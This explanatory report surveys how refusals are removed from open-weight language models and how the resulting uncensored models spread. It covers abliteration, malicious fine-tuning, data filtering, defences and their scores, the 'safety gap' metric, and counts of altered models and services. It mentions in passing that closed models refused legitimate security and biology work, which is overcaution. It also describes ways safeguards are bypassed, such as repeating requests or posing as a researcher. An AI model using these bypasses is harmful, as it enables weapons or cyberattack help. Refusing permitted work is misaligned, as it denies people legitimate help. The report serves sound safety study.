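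Kuo and colleagues argue that both defences fail because they assume an attacker has to teach the model something harmful, when stopping it from refusing is often enough. Adding simulated abliteration to the training reduced the success of the attacks by 10–20%.

Brugere and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing INSEP and six published defences against five attacks on eight models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They scored each defence on how much harm it prevented, but also on the quality of the model's replies and its remaining knowledge, because a defence can prevent harm simply by breaking the model. One general safety method almost eliminated harmful answers from a small Llama model, but that model also refused 86% of harmless requests. Truong's defence had a similar effect on a small Gemma model, which addressed the question in only 17% of its replies.

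On a scale from 0 to 1, undefended models scored 0.47 on average and INSEP scored 0.80. Kuo and colleagues' method scored 0.56, Yu and colleagues' scored 0.39, and Truong's scored 0.38. Each of the six published defences scored lower than no defence on at least one of the eight models, and Yu and colleagues' did so on five. A defence can evidently work well on the model its inventors chose and still do worse than no defence on another.

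INSEP's lead over rival defences needs independent confirmation, because Brugere and colleagues designed both INSEP and the tests. They ran the rival defences at their published settings, although tuning raised one rival's score on a Qwen model from 0.46 to 0.76. The requests that the simulated attackers used to find the refusal direction also largely overlapped with those used to train INSEP. The team did not test harmful fine-tuning, or an attacker who runs a new search for a refusal direction in the defended model. Young recommends testing defences built around the refusal direction against optimisation-based removal, which doesn't require finding a direction.

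This research aims only to make refusal harder to remove. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make the work onerous. That could still stop people from altering a model themselves, but not from downloading a copy that someone else has altered.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training text instead of making refusal harder to remove. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats.

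The filter flagged any document with at least two terms from a list of suspect words. The stricter version discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text and 9% of the more specialised text used in the final stage. A looser version sent flagged documents from the final stage to a second program, which kept those it classified as harmless, so this version discarded only about 5% of that text. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

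O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder test in which the model couldn't compare the options, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtering caused no apparent loss of general ability.

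The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million word fragments of scientific text related to biological threats. This took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors. The filtered models still resisted the retraining, and O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over existing safeguards added after pretraining. Circuit breaking, one of the safeguards they compared, disrupts how a model processes harmful material. It quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

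O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning could cheaply run thousands more. They think good training data is the more likely bottleneck. The relatively harmless dataset of texts and questions they used cost its creators more than $200,000, and data about real weapons might be much harder to assemble.

Filtering doesn't help if the user can supply the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made the models fail even with the abstract. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

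O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model adds little, because a person who can find the right passage could read it themselves. That is convincing when the answer is in a single abstract, but less so for a more capable model, which might combine and explain dozens of papers that a novice could find but not understand. The models in this experiment were too weak to show whether that happens. They were trained on 550 billion word fragments, while leading models are trained on trillions, and they were not trained as chatbots.

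Filtering also seems to work only for some kinds of harm. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered text. Their explanation is that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request doesn't depend on any particular facts. If they are right, filtering can reduce a model's harmful knowledge, but it can't make refusal harder to remove.

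Casper and colleagues similarly conclude from the wider evidence that filtering has produced durable results when it removed a whole field of science, but not when it removed niche topics. OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss was also less successful. Discarding whole documents often throws out useful text along with the unwanted material, so *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual word fragments instead. It also notes earlier findings that a model can be harder to train to refuse requests on a subject if it has seen less of the unwanted material. Imperfect filtering could therefore leave a model with some dangerous knowledge and weaker refusals.

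Cybersecurity may be the hardest case because defending a network takes much of the same knowledge as attacking it. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can make a model less useful for attack while keeping it useful for defence.

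## How much dangerous capability does refusal conceal?

Refusal can conceal nearly all of a model's knowledge about biological weapons from someone who asks openly. It conceals much less of a model's hacking ability, because many models carry out hacking tasks as released. The harm that the concealed knowledge could do is harder to estimate. In the largest public laboratory trial so far, AI models from mid-2025 gave novices little help.

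### Accuracy times compliance

Dombrowski and colleagues use the term "safety gap" for the difference in dangerous capability between a released model and the same model without refusals. The most direct way to measure it would be to ask both versions realistic, high-risk questions and compare their answers with an expert's. The researchers knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They multiply two simpler measurements instead:

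*effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate*

Accuracy is the share of harmless multiple-choice questions the model answers correctly, and the compliance rate is measured on 1,111 openly dangerous questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The safety gap is the model's score with refusals removed minus its score as released.

Take a large model that gets 85% of the multiple-choice questions right. As released, it answers 5% of the dangerous questions, and without refusals it answers 95%:

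*as released: 0.85 × 0.05 ≈ 0.04*

*without refusals: 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81*

For a small model with 55% accuracy, the same change in compliance raises the score from about 0.03 to 0.52. The gap is wider for the large model because its accuracy is higher.

These are round figures from the upper end of the results. The researchers tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. They removed refusals either by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests paired with helpful answers or by abliteration. The table gives some of their biology results, with safety gaps calculated from the published figures.

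| Model | Accuracy | Compliance as released | Compliance after fine-tuning | Compliance after abliteration | Gap, fine-tuning | Gap, abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3B | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Llama 8B | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
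| Llama 405B | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.80 | – | 0.65 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

When the researchers removed refusals from these models, accuracy changed by no more than two points, so the safety training had suppressed answers without removing the knowledge.

The gap grows with size only partly because larger models know more. The score after fine-tuning roughly doubled from the smallest Llama model to the largest. Accuracy rose by a factor of 1.5 and compliance by a factor of 1.4, so almost half of the increase came from fine-tuning removing refusals more completely in the larger model. In the Qwen family, the gap grows mainly because the small models rarely refused even before fine-tuning. As released, the 1.5-billion-weight model answered 75% of the dangerous biology questions, compared with 21% for the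 largest model.

A small safety gap doesn't show that a model is safe. A model released without refusal training would have no gap, because anyone could use its full capability from the start. The model's dangerous-capability score after refusal is removed is a better guide to misuse risk.

Llama-3.3-70B is an exception to the trend. As released, it answered 18% of the dangerous biology questions, while none of the other Llama models in the table answered more than 3%. An older Llama with 70 billion weights answered 39%. Because Llama-3.3-70B refused less often, it has a smaller gap than the 8-billion-weight model despite having more knowledge. Dombrowski and colleagues caution that two model families are too few to establish a general rule about size.

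The formula also doesn't account for how well a model writes. The researchers had another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, grade the models' answers to 100 harmless trivia questions. After fine-tuning, the quality score of the 8-billion-weight Llama fell from 93% to 70%, and that of the largest Llama fell from 97% to 92%. Abliteration changed the Llama models' scores by at most two points. The formula probably overstates what the small fine-tuned models can do, since their multiple-choice accuracy held up while their written answers got worse.

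Fine-tuning can also weaken refusal by accident. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 1,000 examples that contained only safe replies, many of them explicit refusals. The 8-billion-weight Llama then answered 86% of the dangerous biology questions, more than after the deliberately harmful fine-tuning, and the 405-billion-weight model answered 77%. Qi and colleagues had found a much smaller accidental loss of refusals in Llama 2, although they counted only the most harmful grade of answer.

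### How good is the measure?

Guessing alone scores 25% on questions with four options, so a model that knew nothing and answered everything would have an effective dangerous capability of 0.25. A standard correction rescales accuracy so that guessing counts as zero:

*corrected accuracy = (accuracy − 0.25) ÷ 0.75*

Correcting for guesswork lowers an accuracy of 0.55 to 0.40 and one of 0.85 to 0.80. The small model seems to have about two-thirds of the large one's knowledge on the raw figures, but half after the correction. The safety gaps in the round-number example become 0.36 and 0.72, so the gap grows faster with model size than it did before the correction.

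Even this may overstate small models' capability. The smallest Llama scored 57%, only 11 points above the 46% that O'Brien and colleagues got by always choosing the longest option.

Multiplying accuracy by compliance looks like another weakness, because whether a model refuses a question may depend on whether it knows the answer. Suppose a model knows the answers to half of the dangerous questions and responds to half. The formula gives 0.25, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0, if the model refuses every question it could have answered correctly, to 0.5, if it refuses only those it would have got wrong.

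Once refusals are gone, though, the formula's error is small. If a model responds to 95% of questions and knows the answers to 85%, it must answer between 80% and 85% correctly. The formula gives 0.81, which is within that range.

The weaker assumption is that accuracy on harmless questions carries over to harmful requests. One of the multiple-choice questions is whether mustard gas is a solid, a liquid or a gas at room temperature. An attacker would need long, specific answers, without four options to choose from, and one wrong step could ruin the attempt. Dombrowski and colleagues accept that their score will be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones. It could also be too low, because a serious attacker might give the model tools or train it further on dangerous subjects.

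### Malicious fine-tuning

OpenAI tested that more serious attack on gpt-oss before releasing it. Wallace and colleagues call the method malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model as that attacker might, using OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods.

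The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general ability, as measured by tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols in which it had to find errors that another model had inserted.

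Refusal concealed the most on the long-form questions about biological threats. The released version scored 0.0 on them because it refused to answer, while the altered model scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. Refusal concealed little on the other biology tests in OpenAI's own set, which were innocuous enough that the released version seldom refused them. The model remained worse than the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. These results suggest that refusal had concealed a good deal of written knowledge, but that the model still lacked some of the practical skill needed to guide someone through an experiment.

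Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss with a version of OpenAI's hosted model o3 that also answered harmful requests. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. The two models did about equally well on average on four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which a model reaches in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

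The researchers also tested three open-weight rivals: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. The maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open models, but the researchers had not fine-tuned the rivals or given them the same tools. With equal treatment, its lead would probably have been smaller. This supports OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little to what people could already download. However, the study did not show how dangerous the rivals, which were already public, could become.

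Wallace and colleagues acknowledge another limitation of comparing new models with existing ones. Each release may be only slightly more dangerous than the last, but a series of them could still lead to a very dangerous model.

The study also tested whether OpenAI's data filtering had worked. The company had cut several biology-related collections in gpt-oss's pretraining text by about half, but had not done this for o4-mini, a hosted model with similar general ability. After the researchers removed refusals from both models, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, so the filtering had no clear effect. O'Brien and colleagues' stricter filter had worked better. The OpenAI team suggest that an attacker might gain little by restoring the missing text, but they also list extra pretraining on it as something that could make the model more dangerous than their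 tests showed.

METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR considered five of its six urgent requests met, all but the one for clear criteria for calling a model "High" risk. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry internally but did not share them, so outsiders cannot check how close gpt-oss came to them.

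OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the imagined one. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for legitimate purposes and then publishes the result. An attacker could download that version and get more capability than OpenAI measured, without doing the retraining.

### Hacking tasks

Refusal concealed no capability in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues report that the model never refused a task. After they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. In simulated computer networks, it completed no attack without hints.

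Later open-weight models are far better at hacking and seldom refuse such tasks either. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of two 2026 models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model occasionally refused, mostly when asked to work out how software functioned, but the evaluators got past this by repeating the request a few times. The Decoder reports a similar result from a joint British and American government assessment of another open-weight model, Kimi K3, which helped write exploits and carry out attacks.

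Yet in Dombrowski and colleagues' tests, the 8-billion-weight Llama refused about 99% of dangerous questions about hacking. The difference is probably partly due to phrasing. The test questions included a harmful purpose, such as causing as much disruption as possible to an industrial plant. Competition puzzles and security exercises require many of the same skills but don't mention a victim, and a model that refused all such work would be useless to people who defend networks. Refusal can stop someone who states a criminal purpose, but an attacker can leave that purpose out.

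### How far behind are open models?

Refusal can only conceal capability that a model has, and the best open-weight models have usually been weaker than the best hosted ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far, on average, as a closed model released almost seven months before it. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

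The open models were also cheaper to run. One attempt at the simulated attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models in AISI's price comparison. The simulated networks had no defenders responding to the attack, so the results don't show how the models would do against a well-protected company.

Newer measurements give a similar range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) reports this lag for GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on an index of hacking ability. The lag in general ability seems to be shorter. The research organisation Epoch AI put it at four months on average for the first part of 2026, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best open model 93 days behind in December. These figures come from different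 tests and models, so they can't show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of chip export controls and measures to stop developers copying rival models, according to a trade press forecast in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*.

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to use the best hosted models to find and fix weaknesses before an open model can exploit them. AISI warns that its result does not predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

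A model that is months behind can still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser. It worked from security fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had published but that had not yet reached users. Each attack needed only one click from the victim, and the cost was roughly $1,000 per release. An attacker could use that output almost directly, whereas someone with biological knowledge would still have to carry out the work in a laboratory.

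### From answers to laboratory work

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI models help novices with laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they produced was harmless.

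Three of the tasks made up the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), a difference well within chance. People with AI models did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean the models made success less likely.

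The participants' partial progress suggests that the AI models gave a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with AI models reached the step than of the group without them. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but they often produced wrong DNA sequences when participants had to assemble genetic material, and a novice may not notice such errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading a description.

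If a model adds little to what a novice can find online, removing its refusals gives the novice little extra help, even if the model scores high on written questions. The result is especially relevant to gpt-oss because the participants could use o3, and gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 or lower on the biology tests, even after malicious fine-tuning. In August 2025, the knowledge concealed by gpt-oss's refusals was probably of limited practical use to a novice in a laboratory.

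That conclusion doesn't extend to everyone. A trained biologist can spot errors and ask better questions, and so might get much more from the same model. The trial also left out parts of a real attempt, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

Open-weight models have also improved since the trial. They lag closed models by four months on average, so the best ones in January 2026 had about the general ability of closed models from September 2025, which were already newer than those in the trial. It is less certain that they had caught up in biology, because general scores and AISI's hacking results are not enough to establish this. A more direct test of refusal would give one group the released version of a current open-weight model and another group the same model without refusals, then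 compare what each group achieved in the laboratory.

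## How widely are versions without refusal distributed?

Anyone who wants a model that doesn't refuse can usually download one for free. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosts thousands of them, and versions of popular models without refusal tend to appear within days of the original release. Some companies also run these models on their own machines and sell access, so customers don't need the skill to alter a model or the hardware to run it.

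This supply matters because only one person has to remove refusal. Suppose 1,000 people want a model that won't refuse, and ten of them know how to alter one. If the ten keep their versions to themselves, refusal still hinders the other 990. Once one of the ten uploads a version, refusal hinders only people who don't look for that version or can't run it.

### Do the uploaded versions work?

An uploader can call a model "uncensored" without having changed it much, so a count of such models is only useful if they comply with unsafe requests. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, tested 20 modified models from Hugging Face and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests. On average, the unmodified models complied at least partly with 19.2% of the requests, and the modified models with 80.0%.

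A small, poorly trained DeepSeek model raises the average for the unmodified group. It complied with 39% of the requests as released, while the other four models averaged about 14%. The 50 requests include both instructions for making methamphetamine and a poem praising Tibetan independence, which counts as unsafe only under Chinese rules. In the category of harmful instructions, which includes phishing scripts, compliance rose from almost nothing in the unmodified models to more than 75% in the modified ones. The modified models were least willing to produce biased or discriminatory material, perhaps because the people who remove refusals care less about those requests.

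Larger models did not comply more. The model that ranked sixth had about 14 billion weights, fewer than many that ranked below it. Someone with a home computer can therefore get a model that complies as often as a large one, though it will probably contain less knowledge.

GPT-5 graded whether the models had complied, and its grades matched Sokhansanj's own on 99.7% of a sample of 300 replies. The choice of models is a bigger limitation. Sokhansanj found 8,608 repositories (pages where uploaders store a model's files) and used a script to choose the 20 models from them. The script favoured large and recent models from each family, so the average may not hold for the rest.

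Models newly altered by an automated tool for removing refusal may comply even more often. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) describes a test by Alice, a security company that evaluates AI models for their developers. Alice ran a free tool on six models and gave each 110 dangerous requests, on subjects from nerve agents to phishing. The altered versions complied with 96–100% of the requests.

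Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, tested more than 130 models on requests that a terrorist might make. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that every abliterated model failed. The 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 scored 97 out of 100 for refusing as released and about 3 after abliteration. But three in five of all the models failed, and models helped seven to eight times as often when the testers claimed to be researchers instead of terrorists. For some requests, lying plausibly may therefore work nearly as well as using an altered model.

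None of these tests checks whether the answers would work. According to CBS News, Tech Against Terrorism acknowledges that its own benchmark scores only whether a model supplies the requested material.

### Originals and copies

The fullest account of who makes these models comes from 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*. It covers Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026 and separates original modified models, whose uploaders removed the refusals themselves, from compressed copies of those originals. The researchers found 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies:

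*8,164 ÷ 3,471 ≈ 2.4 copies per original*

Compression makes a model small enough for ordinary computers by storing each weight less precisely. The most common size in Sokhansanj's collection was 8.1 billion weights. At the usual 16 bits per weight, and with 8 bits to a byte, such a model takes up about 16 gigabytes. At 4 bits it takes up a quarter of that:

*8.1 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 16.2 billion bytes*

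*8.1 billion × 4 ÷ 8 ≈ 4.1 billion bytes*

The full version fits on a good gaming graphics card, and the compressed one fits in the memory of most laptops. Compression can make a model somewhat less accurate, but Sokhansanj considers the loss acceptable for most practical purposes.

The people who remove refusals are mostly different from those who make copies. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 accounts that had published an original, and 61% of them had published only one. At least 1,011 accounts had published copies, including only 24% of the accounts that had published originals. Copying is far more concentrated than production. Three accounts published 52% of all copies, and the largest published 36%. That account runs a partly automated service and takes requests from the public.

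Some of the copying is incidental to converting popular models in general. The account with the third-largest number of copies has converted more than 26,000 models of every kind, and only 6% of them have had refusal removed.

### What an automated tool changed

Before November 2025, removing refusal by abliteration required understanding how a model works internally and writing some code. A free tool that the developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released late that year automates the whole procedure. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 original modified models a month in the 22 months before the tool appeared and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. During the later period, the number of accounts that had published at least one rose from about 640 to more than 1,055.

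The tool doesn't account for all of that growth. It produced 54% of new originals in early 2026, which gives a rough division of the monthly total:

*made with the tool: 0.54 × 338 ≈ 183*

*made in other ways: 338 − 183 = 155*

Monthly production by other methods had also risen, from 89 to about 155. On these figures, the tool directly produced about three-quarters of the increase. Its true effect could be smaller, because some of its users would otherwise have used another method. It could also be larger, because 21% of all the originals have no record of how their makers removed the refusals.

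People who used the tool were also more likely to publish more than one model. About half published only one, compared with 69–75% of those who used fine-tuning. One account used the tool to alter models from 72 families in 79 days.

The tool has since reached people with a much larger audience. In October 2026 the YouTuber PewDiePie released Ajax, a home assistant built on a 9-billion-weight model from Alibaba. Tom's Hardware's *PewDiePie unveils ‘uncensored’ Ajax AI model built to run on home PCs* reports that he used the same tool to remove the model's refusals. He says he drew the line at harm to oneself or others, but it is unclear what the model will actually decline. Ajax searches the web and manages email and calendars, so many people may install a refusal-removed model without seeking one.

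### Why takedowns leave copies

If Hugging Face deletes an account that produces altered models, copies made by other accounts stay online. One producer had published 192 altered models, and other accounts had made about 1,800 copies of them. Some copies are also outside Hugging Face, in the library of Ollama, a program for downloading and running models at home.

Deleting an account that makes copies has a larger immediate effect, because so few accounts publish them in large numbers. After 10a Labs collected its data, the account with the second-largest number of copies disappeared from Hugging Face, along with all 936 of its copies. 10a Labs says these still circulate as further copies, but doesn't say how many. The originals that the account compressed would remain, and anyone with a suitable computer could compress them again.

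Hugging Face removes some models. Its policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or write malicious code, but a model without refusals may have none of those purposes. In early October 2026 it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had advertised for offensive hacking. In November, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found that the same creator still had another abliterated GLM-5.3 on the site, though users had to accept conditions to download it. The creator claims that this version refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other uploaders were still advertising models for offensive hacking.

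Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning and society, told CBS News that people should not equate "abliterated" with "harmful", because refusals also block useful work. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face's investigators turned to Chinese open-weight models after leading closed models mistook their work for an attack and refused to help. Weidmann is preparing to keep his tool available if hubs start to remove abliterated models, according to the NPR report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, published by WXXI News.

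Downloading these copies also carries some risk. In November 2026 the security researcher Düzgün scanned more than three million Hugging Face repositories and found malware in five uncensored models, according to HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*. One had the name of a prolific producer's model in its title but came from another account. Once an update had activated the malware, it sent passwords saved in the victim's browser to the attacker. Five infected models among many thousands might deter cautious people, but probably not many others.

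### Six counts of different things

Published counts of models with refusal removed range from about 6,000 to 29,000. The counts use different dates and definitions, so they do not form a single series.

Sokhansanj searched repository names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored" and "abliterated" up to September 2025. He found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, including both originals and copies. His search terms also included "roleplay", so some of the models may still refuse requests. When 10a Labs ran a similar search, it had GPT-5 check the results and discarded 30% as irrelevant.

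A keyword search also misses models whose uploaders don't advertise the change. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, looked for them by mapping how models are related, for example when one is a compressed version of another or was trained on a harmful dataset. They then used a machine-learning system, starting from a small set of known examples, to identify more than 11,000 uncensored models. This may be why their total, published in August, is higher than Sokhansanj's from the following month.

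NPR reported "over 6,000" abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. That figure excludes models altered by fine-tuning. In July, Stokel-Walker reported more than 6,500 models tagged with at least one of three common labels for refusal removal. In late September, Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 repositories that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards.

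| Source | Count | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Over 11,000 | August 2025 | Models identified from their links to known examples |
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 | September 2025 | Repositories that match keywords, including copies |
| 10a Labs | 12,360 | March 2026 | Originals, copies, 547 merged models and 178 datasets |
| WXXI News | Over 6,000 | May 2026 | Abliterated models only |
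| Stokel-Walker | Over 6,500 | July 2026 | Models with one of three tags |
| CBS News | Over 29,000 | September 2026 | Repositories advertising models without safeguards |

The jump to 29,000 probably reflects a broader search by Tech Against Terrorism as well as new uploads. 10a Labs found that uploads peaked at about 900 to 1,100 a month in early 2026. At 1,000 a month, its total of 12,360 in early March would have reached only about 19,000 by late September. Faster uploads could also explain the gap, but that seems less likely.

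A count of repositories can include the same altered model several times. If one person abliterates a model and four others upload compressed copies, a search finds five repositories for a single alteration. The 3,471 originals are closer to a count of distinct alterations, but several people may have altered the same release. Repository counts also don't measure use, since a model could sit on the site without anyone downloading it. Download counts don't give the number of users either, because Hugging Face counts another download when the same person runs the model on a new machine.

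The counts have other weaknesses. 10a Labs had GPT-5 classify the repositories in a single pass and didn't check a sample by hand, so nobody knows how many GPT-5 misclassified. 10a Labs also searched only public pages on Hugging Face and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, which left out private repositories, direct downloads and the Chinese hub ModelScope.

For a developer about to release a model, how soon altered versions appear matters more than how many there are. Tech Against Terrorism found that abliterated versions of popular models appear less than three days after release. For one Alibaba model, it found versions advertised as abliterated within a day. The group ran one of them on a laptop, and it answered requests about making a biological toxin and explosives. If that speed is typical, a model popular enough to attract someone with the abliteration tool will be available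 only in its original, refusing form for a few days at most.

### What people build with them

10a Labs also searched GitHub for software that uses models with refusal removed, and found 1,643 applications. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%. Cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each, and the rest included sexual role-play applications and coding assistants.

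GPT-5 classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. This category includes software for hacking, fraud and writing malware, but also content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards, so not everything in it is a criminal tool. Only nine applications were dedicated malware generators. GPT-5 classed every application outside the malicious category as "ambiguous", meaning that it could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. It classed none as simply harmless, although a program that summarises documents might well be. These classifications also lack human checking, and published code is not evidence that anyone has used it to commit a crime.

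New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before the automated removal tool appeared. 10a Labs instead attributes the growth to Ollama, which lets a programmer add a model to an application with very little work. Ollama appears in the instructions of 43% of the applications, compared with 14% for direct downloads from Hugging Face. Dolphin, a family of altered models, is used in 30% of the applications, largely because it is in Ollama's standard library.

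The timing fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, since open-weight models were also improving and AI applications of all kinds were multiplying. Still, application builders evidently had enough altered models before production rose sharply. They mostly chose a few that were easy to install, so thousands more uploads may add little to what people can do. Likewise, an altered model that is hard to run may get little use even though it is public.

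### Paying for access

Few people have the hardware to run a model as large as Kimi K2. Others can use large open-weight models through hosted services, but those services usually supply the released version, with its refusals. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 available through OpenRouter, a large marketplace for hosted models. At that time, someone who wanted a large model without refusals generally had to run it themselves.

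Venice, one of the companies that have changed this, sells access to 144 models, including well-known closed ones and several that it advertises as uncensored. It paid the creator of Dolphin to make a version of a Mistral model with 24 billion weights. Venice says this version refuses 2.2% of requests. The company charges $0.20 per million word fragments sent to one of its uncensored models. It also sells access to a small GLM model altered with Weidmann's tool.

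10a Labs found 73 copies of the model Venice commissioned on Hugging Face, posted by some of the same accounts that copy hobbyists' models. It also found 77 GitHub projects that used either the model or Venice's service, including a clone of WormGPT, a chatbot made for cybercrime.

In September 2026, Abliteration.ai, a start-up in Palo Alto, began selling a more capable model, a version of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. Stokel-Walker reports that in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 developed working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that the company advertises its version for offensive hacking and for testing other AI systems. Part of its market is developers who had complained that Anthropic's Fable 5 refused harmless questions about biology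 and security. The company told Gizmodo that its models still won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm.

Customers can use Abliteration.ai's uncensored models through a web browser or connect their own software to them. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, a summary of reporting by TechCrunch, says that the company had not introduced robust identity checks and was still working on ways to prevent violence. The company offers an optional moderation layer. A co-founder argues that defenders need such models to imitate attackers and move quickly.

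Abliteration.ai runs the model itself, so it could filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. But the company's description of the service, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, promises customers that it will not store their requests or the model's replies. If the company keeps that promise, investigators could not later obtain a customer's requests from it. The remaining obstacles to misuse are the price, any payment records and the few subjects that the company blocks.

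More companies now offer such models. By late October 2026, AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* was advertising refusal-removed versions of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each from several providers. If one provider is unavailable, the service automatically sends the request to another, so a customer who wants one of these models no longer depends on a single company. These listings aren't directly comparable with Sokhansanj's check of OpenRouter, because a service that specialises in abliterated models will naturally list more of them.

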